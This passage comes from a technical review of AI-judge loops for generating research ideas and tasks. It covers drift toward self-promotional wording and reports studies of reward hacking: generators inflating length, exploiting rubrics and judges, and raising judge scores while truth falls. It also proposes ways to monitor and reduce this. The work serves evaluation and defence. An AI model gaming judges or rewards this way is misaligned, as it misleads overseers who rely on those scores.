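If a program sends the same prompt every time and only saves the winning idea, the generator's typical wording won't change, so the tenth batch will look like the first. The saved ideas will still have an average framing effect 0.31 higher than the rest.

Drift needs inheritance. Suppose the winner goes into the next prompt, and the new drafts take over a share h of its framing on average, while varying as much as before. In the wide case, the average framing effect then follows

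next average = h × (current average + 0.31)

With h = 0.5, it levels off at about 0.31. With h = 0.9, it reaches 1.8 after ten rounds and levels off at about 2.8. With h = 1, it grows by 0.31 every round without limit. That could not happen with a real judge, because scores have a maximum and the judge may start to mark down extreme claims. Quality can build up in the same way if the next round inherits it.

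The value of h depends largely on which fields of the record go into the next prompt. If the prompt includes the full text of accepted ideas, the generator can copy their tone. If it includes only their titles, there is less to copy, and if it includes only code, there is almost nothing to copy except comments and variable names.

### Selection that made hypotheses truer

Selection can also work as intended. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested it on hypotheses whose truth they could look up. Their main source was NAS-Bench-201, which lists the accuracy of 15,625 small neural networks. Each hypothesis states that a certain change to a network helps more, or less, when another part of the network has a certain form. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true, so one picked at random would be true 11% of the time.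 Yang and Shi wrote down their criteria before running each stage.

In the ordinary method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote ten hypotheses in one call. In the two-step method, it wrote 30 and then chose ten in a separate call. The instruction for the second call was to keep hypotheses that Sonnet considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 had written this instruction during an automatic search for instructions that produced more true but unexpected hypotheses. The search checked the hypotheses against the table, but Sonnet received no information from it when choosing.

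The main measure was excess truth, the number of true hypotheses in a run minus the number that a panel of other models predicted. Yang and Shi first calibrated the panel's predictions against the table.

| How the run got its ten hypotheses | Share that were true | Excess truth per run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote ten | 79% | 1.10 |
| Wrote 30, kept ten at random | 75% | 1.32 |
| Wrote 30, kept the ten it considered most likely | 82% | 0.91 |
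| Wrote 30, kept ten by the rule | 83% | 2.87 |

The rule raised excess truth by 1.77 hypotheses per run over the ordinary method and by 1.96 over keeping the most likely ones. Both comparisons were preregistered and had p-values below 0.001. Yang and Shi afterwards simulated random choices from the same sets of 30, and these show that the gain came from selecting hypotheses, not from writing more of them.

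The rule raised plain accuracy only slightly, from 79% with the ordinary method to 83%. Most of the benefit came from replacing obvious truths with less obvious ones and avoiding some popular mistakes. The largest single contribution came from avoiding one false hypothesis that the ordinary method often proposed. That hypothesis missed the threshold for truth by 0.07 percentage points on one of three datasets.

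The p-values also overstate the breadth of the evidence, because the same hypotheses recur in many runs. Accounting for this widens the 90% interval for the gain over the ordinary method from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. Removing the ten hypotheses that contributed most reduces the gain from 1.77 to 0.07, although removing the top contributors is bound to reduce it. The gain is also no longer clearly above zero if Sonnet's own expectations replace the panel's. Yang and Shi confirmed the two-step method with only one generator on one benchmark.

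Each hypothesis consists of a change, a condition and a direction, with a one-sentence explanation, so presentation had little room to vary. Truth could also vary a lot within a set of 30. The experiment therefore resembles the wide case in the table above, and it doesn't show what the same step would do with loosely written research proposals.

#### The same search, aimed at a judge's score

Yang and Shi also ran the automatic search with a different goal, to find instructions that raised the sum of two scores from a language-model judge. The judge, Opus 5.5, rated each set of hypotheses from 1 to 10 for novelty and for quality. They then gave these instructions to three generators on NAS-Bench-201 and on HPOBench, a similar table of training settings.

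| Benchmark | Generator | True, ordinary method | True, judge-optimised instructions | Change in judge's total, with explanations | Change in judge's total, without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | +0.67 | +1.17 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | +0.62 | +0.42 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | +0.67 | +1.46 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | +1.42 | +0.21 |
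| HPOBench | Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | +1.92 | +0.71 |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | +0.46 | +0.38 |

The judge's total rose in all six rows, while the share of true hypotheses fell by between 46% and 68%. The number of hypotheses that were both true and doubted by the panel also fell in four of the rows, for example from 6.96 to 2.75 per run for Opus on NAS-Bench-201. This second drop matters because having fewer true hypotheses might be acceptable if more of them were surprising.

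Most of this seems to be a change of content. The search produced an instruction that bans two kinds of hypothesis because experts would find them obvious, but those kinds are the most often true. Accuracy on HPOBench fell from 80–96% to 35–43% even among the remaining kinds, so the ban doesn't explain the whole loss there.

The instruction also required the generator to name a mechanism in each explanation and say why the opposite result would be plausible too. To test whether this wording had raised the scores, Yang and Shi deleted the explanations and had the judge score the hypotheses again. The judge still clearly preferred the judge-optimised hypotheses in four of the six rows, always because of higher novelty scores, so the loop could exploit the judge without the explanations. The explanations did affect some results, adding about 1.2 points for Sonnet and Opus on HPOBench but reducing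 the gain by 0.8 for GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201.

A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave the judge-optimised sets higher novelty scores and lower quality scores in all six rows, so its total rose by at most 0.33. Neither change would have been visible from the total alone. The result comes from one set of instructions from one search, so it is an example of what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

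### Revising one draft many times

A loop can keep rewriting one draft instead of choosing among several. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) has a language model criticise its own output and then revise it. Early results showed gains of 5 to 40 percentage points on various tasks.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) describes a weakness of this method. A language model acting as editor revised essays to satisfy the ratings and comments of an evaluator, which was the same underlying model. As the revisions went on, the ratings diverged from human judgments of the essays, although no training took place. The size of the gap depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the editor and evaluator shared. Using the same model for both roles may have made it easier for the editor to find text that the evaluator overrated. The models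 are old now, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age, because any evaluator's comments can steer the next draft toward whatever that evaluator rates highly.

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) records repeated revision in more detail. Four models each wrote 50 short scientific ideas, one per keyword, and revised each idea eleven times. At each revision, the model saw only its previous version and a one-line instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored the versions for originality, feasibility and clarity.

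The generator never received these scores, so any trend over the twelve turns reflects how models respond to the instruction rather than adaptation to the judge. The study is a useful baseline because a loop with a judge would add selection or feedback to any trend that appears without them.

#### The ocean idea

The most striking example began with the keyword "ocean currents". Claude Sonnet 4 first proposed swarms of tiny sensors that harvest energy and follow currents to map them. By turn 2, it had replaced the sensors with engineered microbes, and by turn 3 with quantum-entangled organisms that sense the past and future. By turn 12, it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography.

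| Turn | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 to 12 | 9 | 1 |

The model was told at every turn to make the idea more novel and surprising, and it did so. The substance changed completely, and the judge flagged that the result was impossible to carry out. The example therefore doesn't show spontaneous drift toward impressive wording. It better illustrates how much depends on the score a loop uses. A program that kept the version with the highest originality would discard the sensors, while one that added the two scores would keep them, by 11 points to 10.

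Another reason for caution is that the judge received all twelve versions together, in order, and was told that a model had been trying to improve the idea. It was instructed to assess each version independently, but knowing the order could still have affected the scores.

#### Vague instructions

In other runs, the feedback was an instruction to improve the idea, make it better or refine it, with no specific goal. To measure how much the wording was still changing, Javaji and colleagues calculated the share of two- and three-word phrases that had not appeared in any earlier turn. The table gives this share at turn 12.

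| Generator | More novel and surprising | More practical and feasible | Improve | Make better | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 75% | 72% | 57% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62% | 58% | 49% | 56% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

When simply asked to improve the idea, Claude was still producing almost as many new phrases at the end as when asked for novelty. When asked to "refine" it, every model stayed closer to its earlier text. Llama mostly repeated itself, even though its final versions in the novelty runs were more than 16 times as long as its first.

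These figures show that vague feedback keeps some generators rewriting, but they count a new mechanism, a new example and a new boast equally. Javaji and colleagues report that the quality of ideas improved early, and that vague feedback often stopped helping or did harm after a few turns. With the request for practicality, by contrast, models such as Claude reached nearly perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by turn 8. Because a specific instruction reliably moved the score it named, the revision prompt is the first thing to check when a loop's ideas all change in the same direction.

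#### Tasks with an answer to check

The same study applied the procedure to code and mathematics, where tests or known answers can show whether a revision helped. With vague instructions, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length in some conditions, and the share that passed their tests fell sharply. Part of this drop may come from the procedure itself, because the model was no longer given the original problem after the first turn and could easily rename or remove something that the tests required.

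In mathematics, longer answers were often more accurate. When the models were asked to explain each step in more detail, final accuracy reached 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama, but when they were asked for an alternative method, it was often below 20%. A text that gets longer with each revision may therefore contain more padding or more reasoning, and research ideas have no answer key to help tell which.

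### Tournaments between hypotheses

Some systems both select and revise ideas. In the AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues at Google described in 2025, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes after a simulated debate. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a chess measure that rises with wins and falls with losses. Other parts of the system rewrite and combine highly rated hypotheses, and the system adds recurring criticisms to later prompts. Wording that wins comparisons can therefore carry over into the next round in several ways.

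The published evaluation tracks Elo ratings as the system runs longer, but not the wording of the hypotheses, so it can't show whether rising ratings reflect better ideas or better presentation. Suppose each generation of hypotheses is equal in quality to the last, but wins 55% of comparisons with it because of its wording. A 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 Elo points, so ratings would rise by about 350 points over ten generations with no improvement in the ideas. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the published ratings suggests that this happened. A tester could check by rewriting early and late hypotheses in the same plain style and having the judge compare them.

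### Environment loops

Running its environments can protect a loop against persuasive wording, but how much depends on what the judge reads, what the program runs and what later rounds receive. The table compares four loops, two of them versions of OMNI.

| Loop | What the model judging interest reads | What runs | What later rounds use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI with a fixed list of tasks | Task names and a list of what the agent already does well | Training and regular tests of the agent | New success rates for the same tasks |
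| OMNI with generated tasks | Tasks the agent can and cannot do, written as code | Training, and code that checks for success | The enlarged set of tasks, again as code |
| OMNI-EPIC | The new task's description and code, beside similar archived tasks | The environment, robot training, and code that checks for success | Similar tasks, both solved and failed |
| Automated Capability Discovery | The new task, beside similar archived tasks | Another language model's attempts at the task | Earlier tasks and their results |

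#### OMNI

In the simplest version of OMNI, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed list of tasks rather than descriptions written by a generator. The tasks were set in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The list had 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. GPT-3 read the task names and judged which were boring. The program then multiplied the chance of training on a boring task by 0.001. Among the rest, it favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing.

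An agent trained on tasks chosen for learning progress alone learned 55 tasks, 9 of them interesting. When the judge's opinion also guided the choice, the agent learned 82 tasks, 14 of them interesting, which was close to the result with a perfect list of interesting tasks written by hand.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues came close to testing matched versions. They added duplicate tasks under other names, such as "gather wood" beside "collect wood", with the same condition for success. The judge labelled the renamed tasks boring, so it treated them as duplicates despite the different wording, as a judge of novelty should.

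In this case, though, the verdict was unhelpful because the agent had no prior knowledge of language and had to learn separately that the two names meant the same thing. When the experimenters added this fact to the judge's prompt, the judge accepted the renamed tasks, and the number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393. The names were short and neutral, so the experiment doesn't test how the judge would treat a task described as original.

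In another version of OMNI, GPT-4 invented tasks for a simulated kitchen. It wrote a paragraph of reasoning, named three new tasks in plain language, and then expressed each as code that checks the state of the kitchen, such as whether a potato is sliced. The next prompt listed earlier tasks as code, without the reasoning, and sorted them by whether the agent could do them. Any praise GPT-4 gave its own suggestions would therefore probably not have reached the next round.

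#### OMNI-EPIC

OMNI-EPIC keeps more of the prose because its generator takes the descriptions of archived tasks as input. If an accepted description stressed the task's novelty, later descriptions could copy that emphasis.

The judge's selection seems too weak to cause much of this by itself. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues present in most detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed to learn 6, and the judge rejected only one as uninteresting. With the spreads of the wide case above, accepting 22 of 23 candidates raises the average framing effect by about 0.02, compared with 0.31 for keeping the best of ten. The generator's prompt also asks for interesting and novel tasks, so descriptions could come to emphasise novelty even without selection.

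Execution limits how much a description can inflate the result, because separate code checks whether the robot has succeeded. But the model that writes the environment also writes this success check. If the description mentions sinking stones and neither the environment nor the check includes them, a robot can still succeed. In a survey of 50 people, the success check agreed with human assessments 72.7% of the time, so it is useful but has a considerable error rate.

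Wording could also have affected two other parts of the evaluation. A long run of 200 tasks involved no robot training and assumed that every task could be learned, so a new task only had to produce working code and satisfy the judge. The measure of diversity in the archive used numerical summaries of the description and the code together, so a new description of old code could make the archive look more varied. Faldor and colleagues found significantly greater diversity with the archive and the judgments of interest than without them. It would be easy to calculate from the saved tasks how much of this difference lies in the code alone.

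#### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune applied the same pattern to language models in 2025. In their Automated Capability Discovery, one model, the scientist, writes tasks that probe what another model, the subject, can do. The scientist compares each new task with similar ones in the archive and drops it if it adds nothing interesting. The subject then attempts each remaining task, and the archive records whether it succeeded.

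The subject's answers provide real evidence about the task, as the robot's training does in OMNI-EPIC. A program can check some answers, but open-ended ones need a language-model judge. The wording of either the task description or the subject's answer could affect that judge's result.

### Descriptions that promise more than the code

An audit in *CODE-SHARP* (2026) gives direct evidence that misleading descriptions can get into an archive. The system collects skills for a simulated agent, each with a description and code. In AI2-THOR, the simulated household that OMNI also used, 4.6% of the skills it admitted were exact duplicates of others, but their descriptions included differences that the code did not implement.

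Here the description can be compared directly with the artifact, and it is wrong, which is stronger evidence of failure than a high novelty score for an unusual idea would be. The figure also leaves out near-duplicates, such as skills with a trivial change to one number, so the share of redundant skills may be higher.

The audit doesn't establish why the duplicates got in. The description may have led the judge to accept the skill, or the judge may never have compared the skill with the right entry in the archive. Showing the judge the same code with an accurate description would distinguish these explanations. The false descriptions also don't establish promotional drift, because a description can claim a difference in modest language, and a single percentage for the whole archive doesn't show whether such claims became more common as it grew.

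### Promotional wording from round to round

The studies in this section show that loops can raise a judge's score while truth declines, that revision keeps changing the text, and that false descriptions can enter an archive. None of them reports how often promotional wording appears in each round, so it is still an open question whether descriptions of ideas or environments become more self-promotional as a loop continues.

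The study by Javaji and colleagues came nearest to an answer. When they had Gemini judge the ideas, they told it to count the buzzwords in every version, defined as trendy, often technical-sounding words that make an idea seem more impressive than it is. The paper reports scores for originality, feasibility and clarity but no buzzword counts. Those counts would show whether the instruction "improve it" is enough to make a model's ideas sound grander over twelve turns. They couldn't show what selection adds, because there was no judge in the loop.

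## Detecting drift and reducing the judge's dependence on wording

Anyone who runs a loop can collect the round-by-round counts needed to detect drift. It helps to save the rejected candidates as well as the accepted ones from the first round on, so that the two can be compared.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Keep a random sample of candidates from every round, including rejected ones, with the full record and the prompt behind each. If quality claims are more common among accepted candidates than among all candidates from the same round, selection favours them. If they become more common among all candidates over time, the generator's wording is drifting.
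2. Count quality claims, authority cues (such as claims of expert approval) and words. Longer texts have more room for claims, so report both the share of texts with a claim and the number of claims per thousand words. A word list finds familiar phrases cheaply but misses new ones, so someone should also read a few dozen texts that the list didn't flag.
3. Rescore the sample after removing self-description. Score the original texts again at the same time, in random order and with one fixed version of the judge. The scores that got texts accepted were partly luck, and an update to the judge model could look like a trend.
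4. Compare a smaller sample with evidence that doesn't come from the judge, either by running the work or by asking experts who don't know which round each text comes from.
5. Run a control loop that keeps candidates at random but has the same generator, prompts and number of rounds. Any drift there has a cause other than the judge's selection. In training, shuffling the scores among answers to the same question gives a similar control.

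The third step is easy when self-description has its own field in the record. In a one-paragraph idea, the tester should delete only the sentences that assert quality and check that every step of the method remains. Deletion can change a score just by shortening the text, so growth in the gap between the two scores over several rounds is more informative than its size in any one round. If later texts lose many more words, the tester can measure the effect of shortening by deleting about the same number of words, in neutral sentences, from another copy.

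#### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a tester samples 60 accepted ideas from each of four rounds. Experts rate 30 ideas from each sample after the tester removes the self-descriptions.

| Round | Ideas with a quality claim | Original score | Stripped score | Gap | Expert rating | Original score with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
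| 10 | 45% | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 70% | 6.9 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 85% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

The original score rises by 1.2 points, but the stripped score, which leaves out the self-description, doesn't rise. In the control loop, the score rises by 0.2, so selection by the judge accounts for about 1.0 of the 1.2 points. The other 0.2 probably comes from the prompts or from text that later rounds inherit.

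If the gap varies between ideas with a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval for its growth is about 0.8 to 1.6. That interval applies only to this run, because ideas in one archive share ancestors. Learning how the system usually behaves requires repeating the run.

The expert ratings are a check on another explanation, that the ideas improved in a way the judge can't detect. The ratings change by −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and an interval of about −0.9 to 0.7. An improvement of half a point is therefore still possible, but an improvement of 1.2 is unlikely.

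Other combinations suggest other causes:

| Pattern over the rounds | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Original score rises, stripped score and expert ratings stay flat | The judge rewards self-description, and the loop exploits this |
| All three rise | The work is improving, even if its wording is also changing |
| Both scores rise, expert ratings stay flat | The judge overrates something other than self-description, such as a type of content |
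| Claims become more common, the gap doesn't grow | The wording drifts, but this judge doesn't reward it |
| Claims become equally common with random selection | The generator's prompt or the inherited text causes the drift |

### Deciding when reward hacking began

Wang, Hao and colleagues needed a rule for the onset of reward hacking in CHERRL, their training system with a built-in bonus. They combined two signals. The gap G(t) is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score at step t. The prevalence M(t) is the share of top-scoring answers (those with a training reward of at least 0.99) that contain the rewarded feature. After averaging each signal over five steps, they defined the onset as

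first step t at which G(t) ≥ g and M(t) ≥ m

They tried gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalence thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They used the most common onset among the 12 combinations as the reference, and the earliest and latest as the range. For self-praise on the medical tasks, the range was only steps 460 to 466. For the required format on the instruction-following tasks, it was steps 301 to 443, because that habit spread gradually.

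The bonus is always either 0 or 0.5, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers received it. The rule therefore detects a habit only after it has become common. Requiring both signals reduces the risk of a false alarm because the first uses a language model to detect the feature and the second uses fixed text patterns.

An ordinary loop has no clean score, so the stripped score could take its place, and the share of accepted texts that contain quality claims could serve as the second signal. This is a proposal, and the thresholds would have to be set from the normal variation in a loop's early rounds.

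#### An agent that searches the logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detection agent that looks for the onset without access to the clean score or the bonus. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards from a finished run. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about which feature has changed, measures that feature with code, and narrows down the step at which it spread.

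The table compares the agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and with a monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 fixed steps.

| Detector | Self-praise, instruction following (reference 478) | Self-praise, medical (reference 460) | Total error over six runs, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 482 | 454 | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 490 | 474 | 198 | 0 |
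| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 470 | 450 | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 490 | 158 | 420 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 332 | missed | 217 over three runs | 3 |

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average. Its largest error, 82 steps, was on the format run, where its answer still fell within the reference range. With access to the training rewards, the fixed monitor again missed three runs, and its total error on the others rose to 300 steps. Comparing texts across time seems to matter more than seeing the scores, which supports keeping samples from every round.

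This is good evidence that an agent can date a known kind of problem after the fact, but the agent worked on complete logs, so it doesn't show that an agent can give early warning. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run had a single, strong bias, whereas an ordinary judge probably has several weaker ones.

### What each remedy removes

Warning the judge or prompting it to review strictly has had mixed results, and both leave the persuasive wording in place. The remedies below change what the judge reads, how it scores, or what the generator receives.

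| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the artifact without its description | Descriptions and self-praise | The judge may not understand the purpose of the work |
| Rewrite every entry in one neutral style | Differences in tone between entries | The rewrite may delete or add substance |
| Require quoted evidence for each criterion | Credit for bare claims | Judging takes longer, and something has to check the quotations |
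| Separate the score from the comments | Direct feedback from the scorer to the generator | An extra model call for each revision |
| Change the rubric | Credit for cheap fragments of an answer | Work on each rubric before training |
| Add judges | Errors that the judges don't share | More model calls |
| Have the judge answer first | The candidate's influence on the judge's own answer | The judge must be able to solve the task |
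| Execute the work | Reliance on text for whatever the test covers | Often far more time and money than judging |

### Removing wording before the judge reads it

The simplest way to judge a generated environment is to judge the artifact alone. A program sends the code to the judge without the description, and it can also delete comments and rename variables, since comments and variable names can both contain claims. This keeps false descriptions like those in *CODE-SHARP* from misleading the judge. But the judge then has to infer the task's purpose from the code, and it may reject an unusual task because it doesn't understand its purpose. One compromise is to have a separate model write a factual description from the code alone.

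When a research idea is untested, the tester can remove only the self-praise, so confident or vague wording remains in the description of the method.

Removing text also can't stop a generator from exploiting the kinds of content the judge scores highly, as Yang and Shi found when they deleted the explanations from their judge-optimised hypotheses. But they only rescored finished outputs, so they didn't test whether artifact-only judging prevents drift. A tester can find out by running the loop with and without the accompanying text shown to the judge.

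Neutral rewriting tries to remove differences in tone while keeping the substance. One model rewrites every entry under the same rules, ideally without knowing which system wrote it, and the judge reads only the rewrites. A generator then gains little from a confident tone, as long as the rewriter preserves the substance. If the rewriter changes the substance, the generator may learn to write text that becomes an attractive idea when rewritten.

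The closest evidence on neutral rewriting comes from Sternlicht and colleagues, who converted ideas to plain plans. The conversion made the three Claude judges less accurate, so rewriting can reduce accuracy, but the test didn't measure how well it removes a framing effect. Before adopting it, a tester should run assertive and cautious versions of the same ideas through the rewriter and check that their scores move closer together and that the judge still separates strong ideas from weak ones.

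### Requiring a quotation for each criterion

A judge can be required to copy the passage that meets each criterion before giving credit. A program then checks that the passage occurs in the work. The stricter regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues supports this remedy for answers that must include concrete content, although they regraded after training and did not use the stricter grades as the reward.

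The rule needs a second condition, that self-praise doesn't count as evidence, because a judge can quote that too. For example, a sentence saying that the method is robust shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. For code, the quotation can come from the program or its test log. For novelty, the judge could be required to quote both the closest earlier work it found and the step of the proposal that differs from it. This novelty check is a suggestion, and it depends on the search finding the right paper.

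### Changing what the rubric pays for

When a score is a weighted sum of criteria, an answer can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy, optional ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

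Suppose a rubric for ideas has three equally weighted criteria: name the closest earlier paper, explain the difference, and propose a test of that difference. If each criterion earns credit separately, naming a paper earns a third of the credit. If a proposal earns credit only by meeting all three, and it meets each of the other two 20% of the time, independently, naming a paper adds on average only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the credit. The generator gains much more by meeting all three criteria.

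The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on a detailed rubric specific to each question, the kind of measure that training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than a clinician, assigned both scores.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
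|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length wasn't the main cause of the damage. Changing how the criteria were combined helped, and asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric here. In science, ProRubric did better, recovering 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

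After training with ProRubric, the medical model still scored well below its untrained version on appropriateness. The group scores are added together, so extra material still raises the total, and the average answer grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after. The experiment didn't target self-praise or test a failure clause that cancels credit for unsupported claims of quality, which would be a natural extension.

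#### Probing a reward before training

The same study includes a check that needs no training. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase raised it by about 1. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the original criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3).

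In the same way, a developer of an idea generator could add an unsupported claim of novelty to an idea. If this raises the reward more than a neutral edit does, training could teach the generator to make such claims.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such weaknesses. One model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but does the task badly. If an independent judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses credit and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

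The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Training with them gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings. The tests covered general tasks, including mathematics, code and chat. Using the method to find rubrics that reward claims of novelty is an untested proposal.

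The confirming judge matters a great deal. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that call for a conclusion their evidence can't support. One question asked for a definite probability, though its evidence included no trials of whether a drug prevents infection. Under a generated rubric, an unsupported answer of 0.0% received full marks and an honest answer received 36 out of 100.

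Across 150 such questions, attackers exploited the rubrics of eleven models in 8% to 26% of cases. On a harder set of 45 questions, Qin and colleagues changed only the final checker, and the measured rate for one model's rubrics rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and 67% with another. A claim that a rubric has become harder to exploit therefore means little without a description of the checker.

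### Separating the score from the comments

If a judge explains its scores to the generator, the generator can repeat the judge's phrases in the next draft. *DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by separating commenting from scoring. One model comments on a research idea, the generator revises it, and a separate scoring call compares the old and new versions with the idea from a real paper. The generator reads the comments but not the scorer's reasons. Training rewards the increase in score from one version to the next.

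The separation removes one direct route, but the score still trains the generator. The published prompts also weaken the separation, because the commenter and the scorer are given much the same list of warning signs and the commenter is also shown the real paper's idea. The commenter's feedback can therefore still indicate what the scorer rewards.

Reward hacking did occur in this system. Very short first drafts made later improvements look larger, and the generator wrote increasingly long ideas during training to keep earning reward. Fan and colleagues responded by penalising ideas shorter than 3,000 or longer than 5,000 characters. Separating the comments evidently wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking. The generator's prompt also calls for an "enhanced novelty claim" with every revision, so claims could become stronger even if no judge rewarded them.

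Nine experts in law, education and biotechnology compared ideas without knowing their source. For novelty, they preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained model's in 69% to 92% of decided cases, depending on the field. The training as a whole seems to have helped, but comparisons with other models can't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the scorer's comments from the generator. Hiding them remains a reasonable design proposal, and a direct test would train two generators that differ only in whether they see the comments.

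### Adding judges

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether additional judges catch the errors of a generator that has learned to satisfy one judge.

Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A hidden check compared each final answer with the known solution but was not used in training. This self-play training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When the reward came from the known solutions instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap to widen.

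Other judges then assessed the same model's wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three, only if all accept | 44% | 55% |

The strict panel still accepted 55% of the errors in the most favourable of three training runs, and 65% on average. Using the panel as the training reward was worse. The panel then accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

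Zhou attributes this to a signal that the judges share. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks plausible, training that makes wrong answers more plausible raises every judge's acceptance rate. No voting rule that counts each acceptance in an answer's favour can remove this shared error. After training, the wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly structured, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic, so deleting self-praise would probably not have exposed them.

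The size of the failure depends on how often the generator is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The pass rate can't exceed 1, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy can reach 0.8 when a generator is right 20% of the time, but only 0.16 when it is right 84% of the time. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the model could reason normally and was right 84% of the time, the gap after self-play was 0.09. The headline result is therefore a stress test and is most relevant where good work is rare.

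The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, scores inflated in three of five runs. The effect can also occur without training. On programming problems, letting a judge choose the best of 16 programs widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

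### Having the judge answer first

A judge told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a smaller sample. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, it accepted 1.2%. The candidate answer was visible in both cases, so the lower rate came from the judge writing its own answer first.

In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate, and a program accepts the candidate only if the two final answers match. Used as a training reward, this check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. The generator didn't become more accurate at mathematics.

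The reason is simple. A wrong candidate passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

The judge solved 93% of the problems, which caps false acceptances at about 7% as long as it answers alone. If the judge and generator learned the same mistakes, they would agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance, but the cap would still hold.

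A judge that can't solve the task gets little benefit from answering it first. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own programs were wrong.

#### Why this doesn't carry over to novelty

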